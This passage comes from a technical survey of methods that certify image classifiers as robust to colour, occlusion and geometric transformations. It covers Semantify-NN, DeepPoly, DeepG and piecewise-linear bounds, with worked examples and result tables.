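This function is 1 up to h = 1, falls to 0 at h = 2, stays there until h = 4, and rises back to 1 at h = 5. Green and blue follow the same pattern, shifted by two and four units. A hue that passes 6 starts again from 0.

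For example, a fully saturated orange with hue 0.5 and lightness 0.5 has red 1, green 0.5 and blue 0. Adding 1 to the hue gives a yellowish green with red 0.5, green 1 and blue 0. Only the green value changes over the first half of this shift, and only the red value changes over the second half. The kinks occur at different values of ε for pixels of different colours.

Saturation is simpler. If R is the original red value, the new one is l + (R − l)/s · clip(s + ε), which changes linearly with ε until the saturation, s + ε, reaches 0 or 1.

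For lightness, let l′ be l + ε clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The new red value is

(R − l)/(1 − |2l − 1|) · (1 − |2l′ − 1|) + l′.

The factor 1 − |2l′ − 1| rises from 0 to 1 as l′ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at l′ = 1, so black and white have no colour. Written as a sum of ReLUs, it is ReLU(2l′) − 2ReLU(2l′ − 1) + ReLU(2l′ − 2). The paper's ReLU expression equals 1 minus this function, which appears to be an error because it contradicts the definition beside it.

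To test these layers, Mohapatra and colleagues searched for the largest change they could certify for each of 200 test images. They used two existing linear-bound verifiers, one for fully connected networks and one for convolutional networks. The table gives averages for two fully connected networks, one with six layers of 2,048 neurons trained on CIFAR-10 and one with four layers of 256 neurons trained on GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset. The last column gives the average smallest change at which a grid search found a misclassification, so the true average limit lies between the last two columns.

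| Dataset and change | Same radius for all pixels | Interval bounds per pixel | Added layers | Added layers and splitting | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hue | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| CIFAR-10, lightness | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| GTSRB, hue | 0.015 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
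| GTSRB, saturation | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| GTSRB, lightness | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The certified hue change for the CIFAR-10 network is 1.7 degrees with interval bounds, 21 degrees with the added layers and 58 degrees when the program also splits the range. A few pieces were enough because colour changes have few kinks. The remaining gap to the grid search is small except for hue on CIFAR-10.

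These averages overstate robustness against every wrong class, because each test targeted one randomly chosen wrong class and the proof rules out only that one. A proof against all wrong classes could cover changes no larger than these, and possibly only smaller ones.

### Occlusion and whole-pixel shifts

For occlusion, in which a square patch hides part of the image, Mohapatra and colleagues test the classifier on every possible patch instead of adding a layer to Semantify-NN. This is feasible because three whole numbers specify a patch, namely the row and column of its top left corner and the length of its side, and only 7,714 patches fit inside a 28 × 28 image. They test shifts by whole pixels the same way. The results are exact because the method doesn't use bounds.

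On MNIST, the average limit on the patch's side length was between 10.6 and 11.6 pixels, depending on the network. On CIFAR-10 it was about 3.3 pixels, and on GTSRB 2.7. For shifts, the averages were between 4.1 and 5.5 pixels on MNIST and between 2.8 and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. No average running time exceeded 1.4 seconds. As with VeriVis, enumeration stops being practical when several such changes occur together, and it does not cover a shift of half a pixel.

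Added layers can help when a patch has a continuous parameter, such as its brightness v. For a fixed position and size, each pixel under the patch has the value v and every other pixel keeps its original value, so the image is linear in v. Brückner and Lomuscio list OccRob, a 2023 system by Guo and colleagues, among the methods that encode occlusion in layers placed before the network.

### Rotation in Semantify-NN

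Rotation is much harder to encode. Instead of bilinear interpolation, Semantify-NN uses its own rule, in which each original pixel has a weight of max(0, 1 − distance to the preimage), and the program divides the weights by their sum. If the preimage lies a quarter of a unit from a pixel both horizontally and vertically, the four surrounding pixels have weights of 0.61, 0.20, 0.20 and 0, compared with 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06 under the bilinear rule. Semantify-NN's certificates therefore apply to slightly different images from those that most other methods cover.

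The added layer treats each of these weights as an activation function of the angle. An original pixel contributes to a given new pixel only when the preimage passes close to it, so its weight is zero for most angles and has a narrow peak that can reach 1. Straight lines fit such a peak poorly, so the linear bounds are very loose even over a range of 2 degrees. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that ordinary splitting would need about 40,000 pieces to give good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and each piece would need a separate run of the verifier.

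Their remedy, implicit splitting, divides the range of angles into pieces without running the verifier separately on each one. At every layer, the program computes the range of each neuron's input for each piece. It then merges these ranges by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. It uses the merged range to build a single relaxation of the neuron's activation function for all the pieces. Splitting tightens the bounds on the rotation weights, while the most computationally demanding part happens only once.

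Mohapatra and colleagues show a limit on what a single run can prove. If a linear-bound verifier certifies a set of images in one run, using the same relaxation for all of them, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. This is because the run produces one linear function of the pixels that is a lower bound on the margin. If this function is positive for two images, it is positive for any weighted average of them. The bound remains valid for the average because each neuron's input stays within the range the verifier used for its relaxation.

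This makes wide ranges of rotation impossible to certify in one run. Averaging two rotated versions of a 3 can give an image that looks like an 8. If the network correctly classifies that image as an 8, no single run can certify both versions as a 3, however finely the program divides the range. The theorem doesn't create this problem for blur or unclipped changes of brightness, contrast and lighting, because averaging two of those images gives another image in the same set.

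A small test on ten MNIST images shows both effects. When each run covered half a degree, the average certified rotation was zero without implicit splitting, 40 degrees with five pieces and 50 degrees with eight. Using 20 pieces added only 0.2 degrees. When each run covered 3 degrees, the average was zero with ten pieces and 30 degrees with 20.

The main experiments used runs of half a degree with 100 pieces each. The table gives average certified rotations in degrees, again for one randomly chosen wrong class. The first two result columns give the rotations a single run could certify.

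| Network | One run, no pieces | One run, 10 pieces | Half-degree runs, 100 pieces each | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |
| GTSRB, 4 layers of 256 | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |

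On MNIST and GTSRB, the certified angles come close to the grid search limit. On CIFAR-10 they reach less than half of it, and the experiment does not show whether the networks fail at some angle between the certified one and the limit or the bounds are too loose. The combined procedure also still requires a lot of computation, since certifying 46 degrees in half-degree steps takes more than 90 runs for one image.

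### Interval arithmetic applied one operation at a time

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) used a different approach to give the first proofs of robustness to rotation with interpolated pixel values. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* introduced their verifier DeepPoly, which propagates linear bounds in much the same way as CROWN. To handle rotation, they computed an interval for each pixel of the rotated image and gave the resulting box to DeepPoly. One box for the whole range of angles was too imprecise, so they divided the range into smaller ones and proved the property for each.

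The property is stronger than robustness to rotation alone, because every pixel of the original image may change by a small amount, up to ε, before the image is rotated. This makes the pixel bounds only slightly harder to compute. Each rotated pixel is a weighted average of original pixels, so it also changes by at most ε.

As Balunović and colleagues describe the method, it passes the angle through each operation in turn and keeps only an interval after every step. The pixel at (5, 1) from the earlier worked example shows what this costs. On that grid, where neighbouring pixels are two units apart, a clockwise rotation by θ moves the preimage to

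(5 cos θ − sin θ, cos θ + 5 sin θ).

For angles from 0 to 45 degrees, cos θ lies between 0.71 and 1 and sin θ between 0 and 0.71. Interval arithmetic puts the vertical coordinate between 0.71 and 4.54, but its true range is 1 to 4.24. The lower limit is too low because it combines the cosine of 45 degrees with the sine of zero, and no angle has both. The bounds on the horizontal coordinate are exact here because both terms decrease as the angle grows.

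A larger loss comes from treating the two coordinates as independent. The preimage moves along an arc through three interpolation cells, but the intervals form a rectangle around the arc that touches six. One corner of the rectangle is about 2.2 units from the nearest point of the arc, more than the distance between neighbouring pixels. The interval for the new pixel may therefore have to include the brightness of parts of the image that the preimage never reaches.

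Interpolation can loosen the bounds further. Suppose the four pixels around the preimage all have the value 0.8, so the result is 0.8 wherever the preimage lies in the cell. On a grid with unit spacing, let the preimage be between 0.2 and 0.4 units from the left side of the cell and between 0.3 and 0.5 from the bottom. Computed separately, the four bilinear weights have these ranges:

| Corner | Weight |
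|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Bottom right | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Top left | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| Top right | 0.06 to 0.20 |

The true weights always add up to 1, but these intervals allow any sum from 0.64 to 1.44. Interval arithmetic therefore places the new pixel between 0.51 and 1.15, even though its true value never changes. A program can avoid this loss by evaluating the bilinear formula at the four corners of the rectangle, where the formula takes its smallest and largest values, but this still ignores the relation between the two coordinates.

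Replacing the intervals with linear bounds at every step reduces the looseness without removing it. For example, suppose u and v each lie between 0 and 1. A linear upper bound on their product must be at least 0 when both are 0 and at least 1 when both are 1, so it must be at least 0.5 when both are 0.5, where the true product is 0.25. If v is always equal to 1 − u, the product never exceeds 0.25, and bounding the whole expression u(1 − u) directly can give that limit. A program that bounds multiplication for any u and v in their ranges cannot use the relationship between them, so it passes the looser bound on to the next operation.

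Balunović and colleagues built such linear bounds for the additions and multiplications in geometric transformations. They certified more images this way than with intervals, but fewer than when they bounded the complete pixel-value function directly.

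## Linear bounds on pixel values by sampling and optimisation

DeepG, a system by Balunović and colleagues, treats the whole calculation from transformation parameters to pixel value as a single function. It fits a tight linear bound using a few sampled parameter values. To make the bound sound, it then computes how far wrong the bound could be anywhere in the parameter box and shifts it by that amount. DeepG repeats this for the lower and upper bound of every pixel, and for every piece of the parameter box if the user has split it.

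### The best line for one pixel

Write p(κ) for the value of one pixel of the transformed image. A linear lower bound has the form w · κ + b. Many such lines are sound, including useless ones such as the constant −100. DeepG looks for the sound line with the smallest average gap,

L(w, b) = (1/V) ∫ (p(κ) − w · κ − b) dκ,

where the integral runs over the box and V is the volume of the box. For the upper bound, it minimises the average gap on the other side. Together, these two choices minimise the volume of the region between the bounds. With several parameters, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

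The average of p over the box doesn't depend on which line DeepG chooses, and the average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre. The best lower bound is therefore the sound line that is highest at the centre. The hard part is ensuring soundness, because the line must not exceed p at any of the infinitely many points in the box, and p has bends and kinks.

### Step 1: fitting a line to sampled values

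DeepG draws N parameter values at random from the box and computes the pixel value at each. It then minimises the average gap between the line and these N pixel values, requiring only that the line lie on or below them. The objective and the N conditions are all linear in w and b, so this is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

The best line always touches at least one sampled value. Cohen and colleagues prove this by noting that a line strictly below all the samples could move up a little, reducing the average gap without breaking any condition. With one parameter, there is always a best line that touches two samples.

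DeepG's running example uses the pixel at (5, 1) from the earlier rotation of an MNIST digit. It splits the range of angles from 0 to π/2 in half and works on the piece from 0 to π/4. It samples the clockwise angle φ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, where the pixel values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which passes through the first and last samples. The sampled values fall faster as φ grows, so the other three lie above the line.

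Outside the sampled angles, the line is too high. At φ = π/4 it gives 0.36, but the pixel value is about 0.30. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value of 1.

### Step 2: bounding the worst violation

The violation at κ is the amount by which the fitted line exceeds the pixel value:

f(κ) = w · κ + b − p(κ).

DeepG needs an upper bound on f over the whole box. Sampling cannot provide one, so DeepG uses a bound on the slope of f. If the slope is at most G in absolute value on an interval with centre c and half-width r, then f is at most f(c) + G · r on that interval. With several parameters, DeepG adds one such product for each.

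This limit is usually far too high on a wide box, so DeepG applies branch and bound. It keeps a list of boxes, each with its own upper limit, and repeatedly splits the one with the highest limit. It evaluates f at the centre of each new box and records the largest violation v found so far. It discards a box once its upper limit is at most v + ε, where the user chooses the tolerance ε. When no boxes remain, the true maximum lies between v and v + ε.

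The seven-pixel image from earlier is small enough to work through by hand. As the image shifts by s, the pixel at position 3 has the values 0.3, 0.4, 1, 0.8 and 0.1 at s = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and changes linearly in between. Suppose the box runs from −2 to 2 and step 1 sampled only s = −1, 0 and 1. The fitted lower line is then 0.6 + 0.2s.

| Range of s | Violation at the centre | Steepest slope of the violation | Upper limit on the violation |
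|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.4 + 0.9 · 2 = 1.4 |
| −2 to 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 |

Between 0 and 2 the violation only rises, so its maximum there is exactly 0.9, at s = 2. When the slope limits show that f only rises or only falls along one parameter, DeepG uses this shortcut and keeps only the end of that parameter's range with the higher violation. The left half cannot exceed 0.4, so the search ends after one split.

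Lowering the line by 0.9 gives −0.3 + 0.2s, which is sound but loose. The best sound line is 0.2 − 0.05s, which joins the pixel values at the two ends of the range and is half a unit higher than the lowered line at the centre. DeepG would have found this line directly if it had sampled at s = −2 and s = 2. Badly placed samples make the final bound looser, but it is still sound.

DeepG computes the slope limits by differentiating the transformation formula with the chain rule, using an interval in place of each number. For a clockwise rotation, the slope of the pixel value per radian is

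x · I_y − y · I_x,

where (x, y) is the preimage, and I_x and I_y are the slopes of the interpolated image in the two directions. On DeepG's grid, with neighbouring pixels two units apart and values from 0 to 1, neither image slope can exceed 0.5 in size. The slope for the pixel at (5, 1) therefore cannot exceed about 3.6 per radian, whatever the image shows. Using the actual brightness differences in the cells that the preimage crosses gives a lower limit.

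Interval arithmetic is as loose here as it was when Singh and colleagues used it on the pixel values themselves, but the looseness does not worsen DeepG's final bound. The search continues until its result is within ε of the true maximum, so a looser slope limit only means more splits and more computing time.

With several parameters, the program also has to choose which side of a box to cut. The usual rule is to cut the longest side. DeepG multiplies each side's length by the slope limit for that parameter and cuts the side with the largest product, since it contributes most to the upper limit. Balunović and colleagues report that cutting this way and using the shortcut for one-way slopes both made the search converge faster.

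### Step 3: shifting the line

The last step lowers the fitted line by v + ε. In the running example, the search with ε = 0.02 gives v = 0.08, so the line moves down by 0.10 and becomes 0.97 − 0.90φ. The table shows a check of this line at the sampled angles and at π/4, which was not sampled.

| φ | Pixel value | Fitted line, 1.07 − 0.90φ | Sound line, 0.97 − 0.90φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
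| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| π/4 ≈ 0.785 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The sound line is below the pixel value at all six angles in the table. The search in step 2 proves that the bound also holds between those angles, which the six values alone cannot establish.

DeepG finds the upper bound the same way. For the five rounded values, the linear program gives 1.02 − 0.25φ before any correction. At π/4 this line is at 0.82, more than half a unit above the pixel. The curve bends too much for two straight lines to stay close to it over 45 degrees. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Balunović and colleagues noted that splitting the interval again at π/8 would greatly shrink the area between the lines in this example.

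### What the optimality theorem means

Balunović and colleagues prove that DeepG's bounds are asymptotically optimal. Let (w*, b*) be the sound lower line with the smallest average gap. For any δ > 0, with enough samples, DeepG's average gap differs from that of (w*, b*) by less than δ + ε with high probability. The same holds for the upper bound. The bounds are sound whichever samples are drawn, so the probability concerns only how tight they are.

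"Optimal" here means the least volume for each pixel separately, and bounds that are optimal in this sense can give a looser bound on the network's margin than others would. Suppose that a parameter θ runs from 0 to 1, a pixel has the value θ², and the margin is that value plus 0.1, so it is never below 0.1. The sound lower line that is highest at θ = 0.5 is θ − 0.25, with an average gap of 0.083. Substituting it into the margin gives θ − 0.15, which is negative near θ = 0, so the proof fails. The constant lower limit 0 has an average gap four times as large, but it proves the property because it bounds the margin below by 0.1.

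The line with the least average gap is most accurate near the middle of the box, but the margin may be smallest at an edge. Splitting the box into two equal pieces helps in this example, because the best lines then guarantee a margin of at least 0.0375. DeepG computes its lines without reference to the network, so it cannot take the margin into account. This also means that the same bounds can be used for any classifier that takes the image as input.

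The theorem also does not guarantee that the best pair of lines will be close together, because how close they can get depends on how straight the pixel-value function is. Batten and colleagues later replaced each line with several joined pieces, but found that a single line describes the input set just as well for very small transformations.

### How the verifier keeps the parameters shared

Balunović and colleagues pass the bounds to DeepPoly. As *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) explains, DeepPoly gives every variable a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the variables before it. In this application the transformation parameters come first, then the pixels, then the neurons layer by layer.

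Like CROWN, DeepPoly works backwards from the margin. According to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), to compute a lower limit, this back-substitution replaces each variable with its linear lower bound if its coefficient is positive and its linear upper bound if its coefficient is negative. Once the expression is in terms of the pixels, substituting their linear bounds leaves only the parameters, and the verifier minimises the result over the parameter box.

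For example, suppose that the expression has become x₁ − x₂, that θ runs from 0 to 1, and that DeepG's bounds are

0.9 − 0.6θ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.0 − 0.6θ and 0.6 − 0.6θ ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.7 − 0.6θ.

To bound x₁ − x₂ from below, the verifier subtracts the upper bound for x₂ from the lower bound for x₁. The terms in θ cancel and leave 0.2, so the difference is at least 0.2 for every θ. With interval bounds, x₁ could be as low as 0.3 and x₂ as high as 0.7, so the lower bound would be −0.4.

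Even with a shared parameter, each pixel can lie anywhere between its own two lines for any fixed θ, independently of the others. In the example, the true difference could be as large as 0.4, and the two gaps of 0.1 remove half of that. An input image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so even small gaps can add up to a large loss in the margin. This is a good reason to minimise the gaps, although the smallest average gap does not guarantee the best result.

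### Certified rates

The main experiment uses 100 test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. According to Cohen and colleagues, the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks have 9,618 neurons in two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 networks have 45,216 in three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Balunović and colleagues trained a separate network for each row of the table on randomly transformed images and images with adversarial pixel noise. This training makes certification much easier.

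Before certifying, they attacked each image with 100 random transformations from the allowed range. The interval baseline used the same pieces of the parameter box as DeepG and roughly the same computing time. All ranges in the table extend equally in both directions. The last column gives the images that the attack did not break and DeepG did not certify. All figures are percentages of the correctly classified images.

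| Dataset and transformation | Broken by attack | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 | 12.2 |
| MNIST: shift 2 pixels each way | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 22.0 |
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 66.0 |
| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 72.0 | 28.0 |
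| Fashion-MNIST: scaling 20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 | 18.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST: rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 25.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST: scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shearing 2% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 56.6 | 39.9 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 41.8 |

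Interval bounds certified some images when the transformation had one parameter and almost none when it had several. DeepG certified between 34 and 72 per cent of images for the composed transformations, but these cover small ranges. A brightness change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a rotation of 1 degree moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by less than half a pixel.

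### What the undecided images could be

DeepG certified 34 per cent of MNIST images against scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness changes together, so the share that is safe could be anywhere from 34 to 100 per cent. The network may misclassify some of the remaining 66 per cent under an allowed transformation, while others may be safe but uncertified because DeepG's or DeepPoly's bounds were too loose. The experiment does not show how many images fall into each group.

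The attack is also weak, because a hundred random points are few for a box with four parameters. A regular grid of about that size would have only three values per parameter. An attack rate of zero is therefore much less informative for a composed transformation than for a single rotation.

Cohen and colleagues later ran DeepG on the MNIST rotation network with two piece sizes. With pieces of 6 degrees, it certified 86 of the 98 correctly classified images, which matches the original 87.8 per cent. With pieces of 1 degree, it certified all 98. The 12 images that the coarser run left undecided were therefore safe, and only loose bounds had prevented the proof. We cannot infer the same for the composed transformations, where some of the undecided images may well be unsafe.

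### Comparison with bounds built one operation at a time

Because interval arithmetic is an easy baseline to beat, Balunović and colleagues also compared DeepG with the hand-made linear bounds for additions and multiplications from the previous section. They call these bounds Polyhedra, after a more general and much slower method for tracking linear relations between variables. The table gives the percentage of images certified for three small transformations.

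| Transformation | Intervals | Polyhedra, one operation at a time | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 0.25 | 0 | 14 | 90 |
| Scaling, 4% | 0 | 23 | 75 |
| Shearing, 10% | 0 | 12 | 38 |

The Polyhedra bounds are linear in the parameters, as DeepG's are, so they also keep the parameters shared between pixels. But they are looser, and for translation this prevented certification of most of the images that DeepG could certify.

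### How many samples DeepG needs

The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular number of samples. Balunović and colleagues tested how fast the bounds improve in practice on rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5 per cent, varying both the number of samples and the tolerance ε.

| ε | Samples | Average distance between the two bounds | Time to compute the bounds (s) | Certified (%) |
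|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.032 | 1.1 | 54.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.010 | 1.2 | 96.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 4.9 | 97.8 |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 46.1 | 98.2 |

Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 took only a tenth of a second more and raised the certified rate by over 40 percentage points. The two further refinements together added 1.7 points and took almost 40 times as long. The distance between the bounds hardly changed in the last row, which suggests that most of the remaining 0.005 comes from the curvature of the pixel-value function, so more samples cannot remove it.

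The first two distances are smaller than the printed formula allows. The formula moves each line outwards by v + ε, which should leave the bounds at least 2ε apart on average, or 0.2 in the first row. The implementation probably moves each line only by the highest upper limit left in the search, which can be well below v + ε.

### Running time and larger networks

DeepG solves one linear program and runs one branch-and-bound search for every bound. For a 28 × 28 image with two bounds per pixel and ten pieces of the parameter box, that makes 15,680 of each. The same NeurIPS reviewer said this seemed to require a great deal of computation and suggested reducing it by accepting a looser correction in step 2 and splitting the parameter box further only where the verifier fails.

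Whether that saves time depends on how long the verifier takes, since every additional piece requires another verifier run. Balunović and colleagues tested two larger CIFAR-10 networks on rotations of up to 2 degrees, using a data-centre graphics processor. Computing the bounds took 25 seconds on average, and verification took many times longer. The reviewer accepted this difference as a good reason to make the bounds as tight as possible before running the verifier.

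| | ResNet-Tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 312,000 | 558,000 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images (%) | 83.8 | 40.2 |
| Certified with intervals (%) | 1.3 | 77.8 |
| Certified with DeepG (%) | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Verifier time per image (s) | 528 | 1,652 |

For ResNet-18, interval bounds did almost as well as DeepG's. This network was trained with DiffAI, which is designed to make a network easier to certify but reduced its accuracy to only 40.2 per cent. If the certification rates also exclude misclassified images, as in the main experiment, DeepG certified about 76 per cent of all images for ResNet-Tiny and about 33 per cent for ResNet-18.

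On the small networks, computing the bounds can itself take a long time when the settings are strict. Cohen and colleagues measured the total time for DeepG and DeepPoly on an older processor, and note that their times are longer than the original ones. An MNIST image took 48 seconds with 6-degree pieces and 211 seconds with 1-degree pieces, although the 1-degree run used fewer samples and a looser tolerance. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees in 1-degree pieces, each image took about 40 minutes. Later versions for graphics processors reduce this to seconds.

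## Piecewise-linear bounds and bounds computed on graphics processors

DeepG bounds each pixel's value with one line below and one above. A single line cannot follow a value that rises and then falls, and computing the lines can take minutes per image. Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side, which gives tighter bounds but requires a slower kind of verifier. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, keeps single lines but computes them fast enough on a graphics processor that a user can divide the parameter box much more finely.

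### Several lines on each side of the curve

If p(κ) is the value of one pixel, the piecewise-linear bounds have the form

max (wⱼ · κ + bⱼ) ≤ p(κ) ≤ min (vⱼ · κ + cⱼ),

where j runs from 1 to the number of lines, q. A pixel value lies above the maximum of several lines exactly when it lies above every one of them, so the lower bound is just q linear inequalities that hold at the same time. Each inequality allows a half-space of pairs (κ, pixel value), and an intersection of half-spaces is convex. If the lower bound were the minimum of the lines instead, the pixel would only have to lie above one of them, and the set would generally not be convex.

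The seven-pixel image from earlier shows how extra lines tighten the bound. As the image shifts by s from −2 to 2, the pixel at position 3 takes the values 0.3, 0.4, 1, 0.8 and 0.1 at the whole-number shifts. A single sound upper line must be at least 1 at s = 0, so its average height over the range is also at least 1. Taking the lower of the two lines 1 + 0.35s and 1 − 0.2s at each shift gives an upper bound that equals 1 at s = 0 and decreases on both sides.

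| Bounds | Average upper bound | Average lower bound | Average distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line on each side | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two lines above, one below | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Convex hull of the curve | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Range split at s = 0, one line on each side per half | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains the curve, so no number of lines can give a tighter bound. Here the best single lower line already forms the bottom edge of the hull, so adding more lines below the curve doesn't tighten the bound. Splitting the range improves the lower bound because the verifier then works on two convex regions whose union need not be convex, but the verifier has to run twice. Batten and colleagues' main argument for piecewise-linear bounds is that each extra line requires only a small linear program, whereas each extra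 piece of the parameter box requires another call to the verifier.

### Fitting the lines

Fitting all q lines together is difficult because the region where one line is the highest depends on all the others. Batten and colleagues first divide the parameter box into q parts, then solve a separate linear program for each line. Line j minimises the average gap over the samples in part j, but it must stay below the samples in the whole box because the bound is the maximum of all the lines at every point. They prove that the result is never better than the joint optimum and that some division of the box attains it, but they have no practical way to find that division.

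Their experiments use q = 2 and a rule of thumb for where to divide the range. The program first fits a single line for each bound. It then divides the range for the upper bound at the sample farthest above the single lower line, and the range for the lower bound at the sample farthest below the single upper line. In the example, the lower line is 0.2 − 0.05s, and the pixel value is farthest above it at s = 0, where the peak is. Durand and colleagues, who later reimplemented the code with several corrections, list using two lines for both bounds as one of their changes, so the original probably used two lines for only one of each pixel's bounds.

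The fitted lines are guaranteed to hold only at the sampled points, so the program must still shift them by an upper bound on the largest violation, as DeepG does. It checks each line only over the region where that line is the highest, which takes about as long as checking one line over the whole box. These regions should end where the lines cross, but the paper's appendix divides them at the sample used for fitting. If the lines cross elsewhere, the search checks the wrong line over a short stretch.

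### Slope limits at kinks

The search for the worst violation needs a Lipschitz constant, but the violation is not differentiable everywhere. The pixel-value function has no slope at cell boundaries, and a piecewise-linear bound adds a kink wherever two lines cross. Proposition 3 of Batten and colleagues shows that the program can ignore these points and, for each parameter, use the largest absolute slope among the remaining points as a valid Lipschitz constant.

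With one parameter, this holds because the change in a function between two points is the integral of its slope between them. The kinks are isolated points, so they add nothing to the integral. In the seven-pixel example, the pixel value has slopes of 0.1, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.7 between whole-number shifts. Between any two shifts, it therefore changes by at most 0.7 times the distance between them, even though it has no slope at the whole numbers.

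The argument requires a continuous function. Nearest-pixel rounding produces a function that jumps and has zero slope everywhere else, so the rule would incorrectly give a Lipschitz constant of zero.

With several parameters, a straight path between two points in the box can run entirely along a kink, so that no point on the path has a full gradient. Batten and colleagues use a known lemma to show that the slope along such a path is no steeper than the limit that the gradients at differentiable points give for the same direction. Their program computes a range of slopes for each interpolation cell that the preimage can reach, then uses the most extreme values.

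### Why these bounds need a mixed-integer verifier

DeepPoly replaces each pixel with a single linear expression when it works backwards from the margin, so if a pixel had two lower lines, DeepPoly could use only one. Batten and colleagues instead use VENUS, a complete verifier that turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

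Each line becomes one more constraint that links a pixel to the transformation parameters. For a ReLU with output y and an input x between l < 0 and u > 0, the standard encoding adds a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, these constraints force y = x, and if δ = 0, they force y = 0, so the encoding is exact. The solver may have to search many combinations of zeros and ones, and their number doubles with every such ReLU. According to Durand and colleagues, no method gives complete answers for piecewise-linear bounds with less computation.

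The program can also include other linear constraints. Batten and colleagues require every pixel to lie in its valid range. This removes impossible images from the relaxation, such as those allowed when DeepG's upper line exceeds 1 at one end of a box, as it can.

### How much tighter the bounds are

Batten and colleagues measured the share of the area between the single-line bounds that the piecewise bounds remove, averaged over all pixels. For rotation, this share kept growing up to 15 degrees. For scaling, it peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then fell, and shearing and translation behaved similarly. The method works best on a curve with one sharp peak or dip. When a curve has many, the two lines in a bound must be nearly parallel to stay entirely above or below it, so the bound is little tighter than a single line.

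Durand and colleagues reran the original method and reported absolute areas. On MNIST, the average area was 0.0095 for 5 degrees of rotation and 0.093 for 20 degrees. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.011 and 0.151 for the same rotations. Quadrupling the range therefore multiplied the area by about 10 on MNIST and 14 on CIFAR-10, even with the extra lines.

The main verification test used 50 MNIST images, one set of bounds for the whole range, and a single call to VENUS with a 30-minute limit. The convolutional network has two layers, and the fully connected networks have two and six layers. The table gives percentages of images; the remaining images reached the time limit.

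| Network and transformation | Verified, single lines | Verified, piecewise | Counterexample, single lines | Counterexample, piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, rotation 10° | 20 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Convolutional, shearing 0.2 | 18 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional, scaling 1.3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Convolutional, translation 0.15 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Six layers, rotation 15° | 0 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
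| Two layers, rotation 5° | 26 | 28 | 74 | 72 |
| Two layers, shearing 0.2 | 20 | 26 | 80 | 74 |

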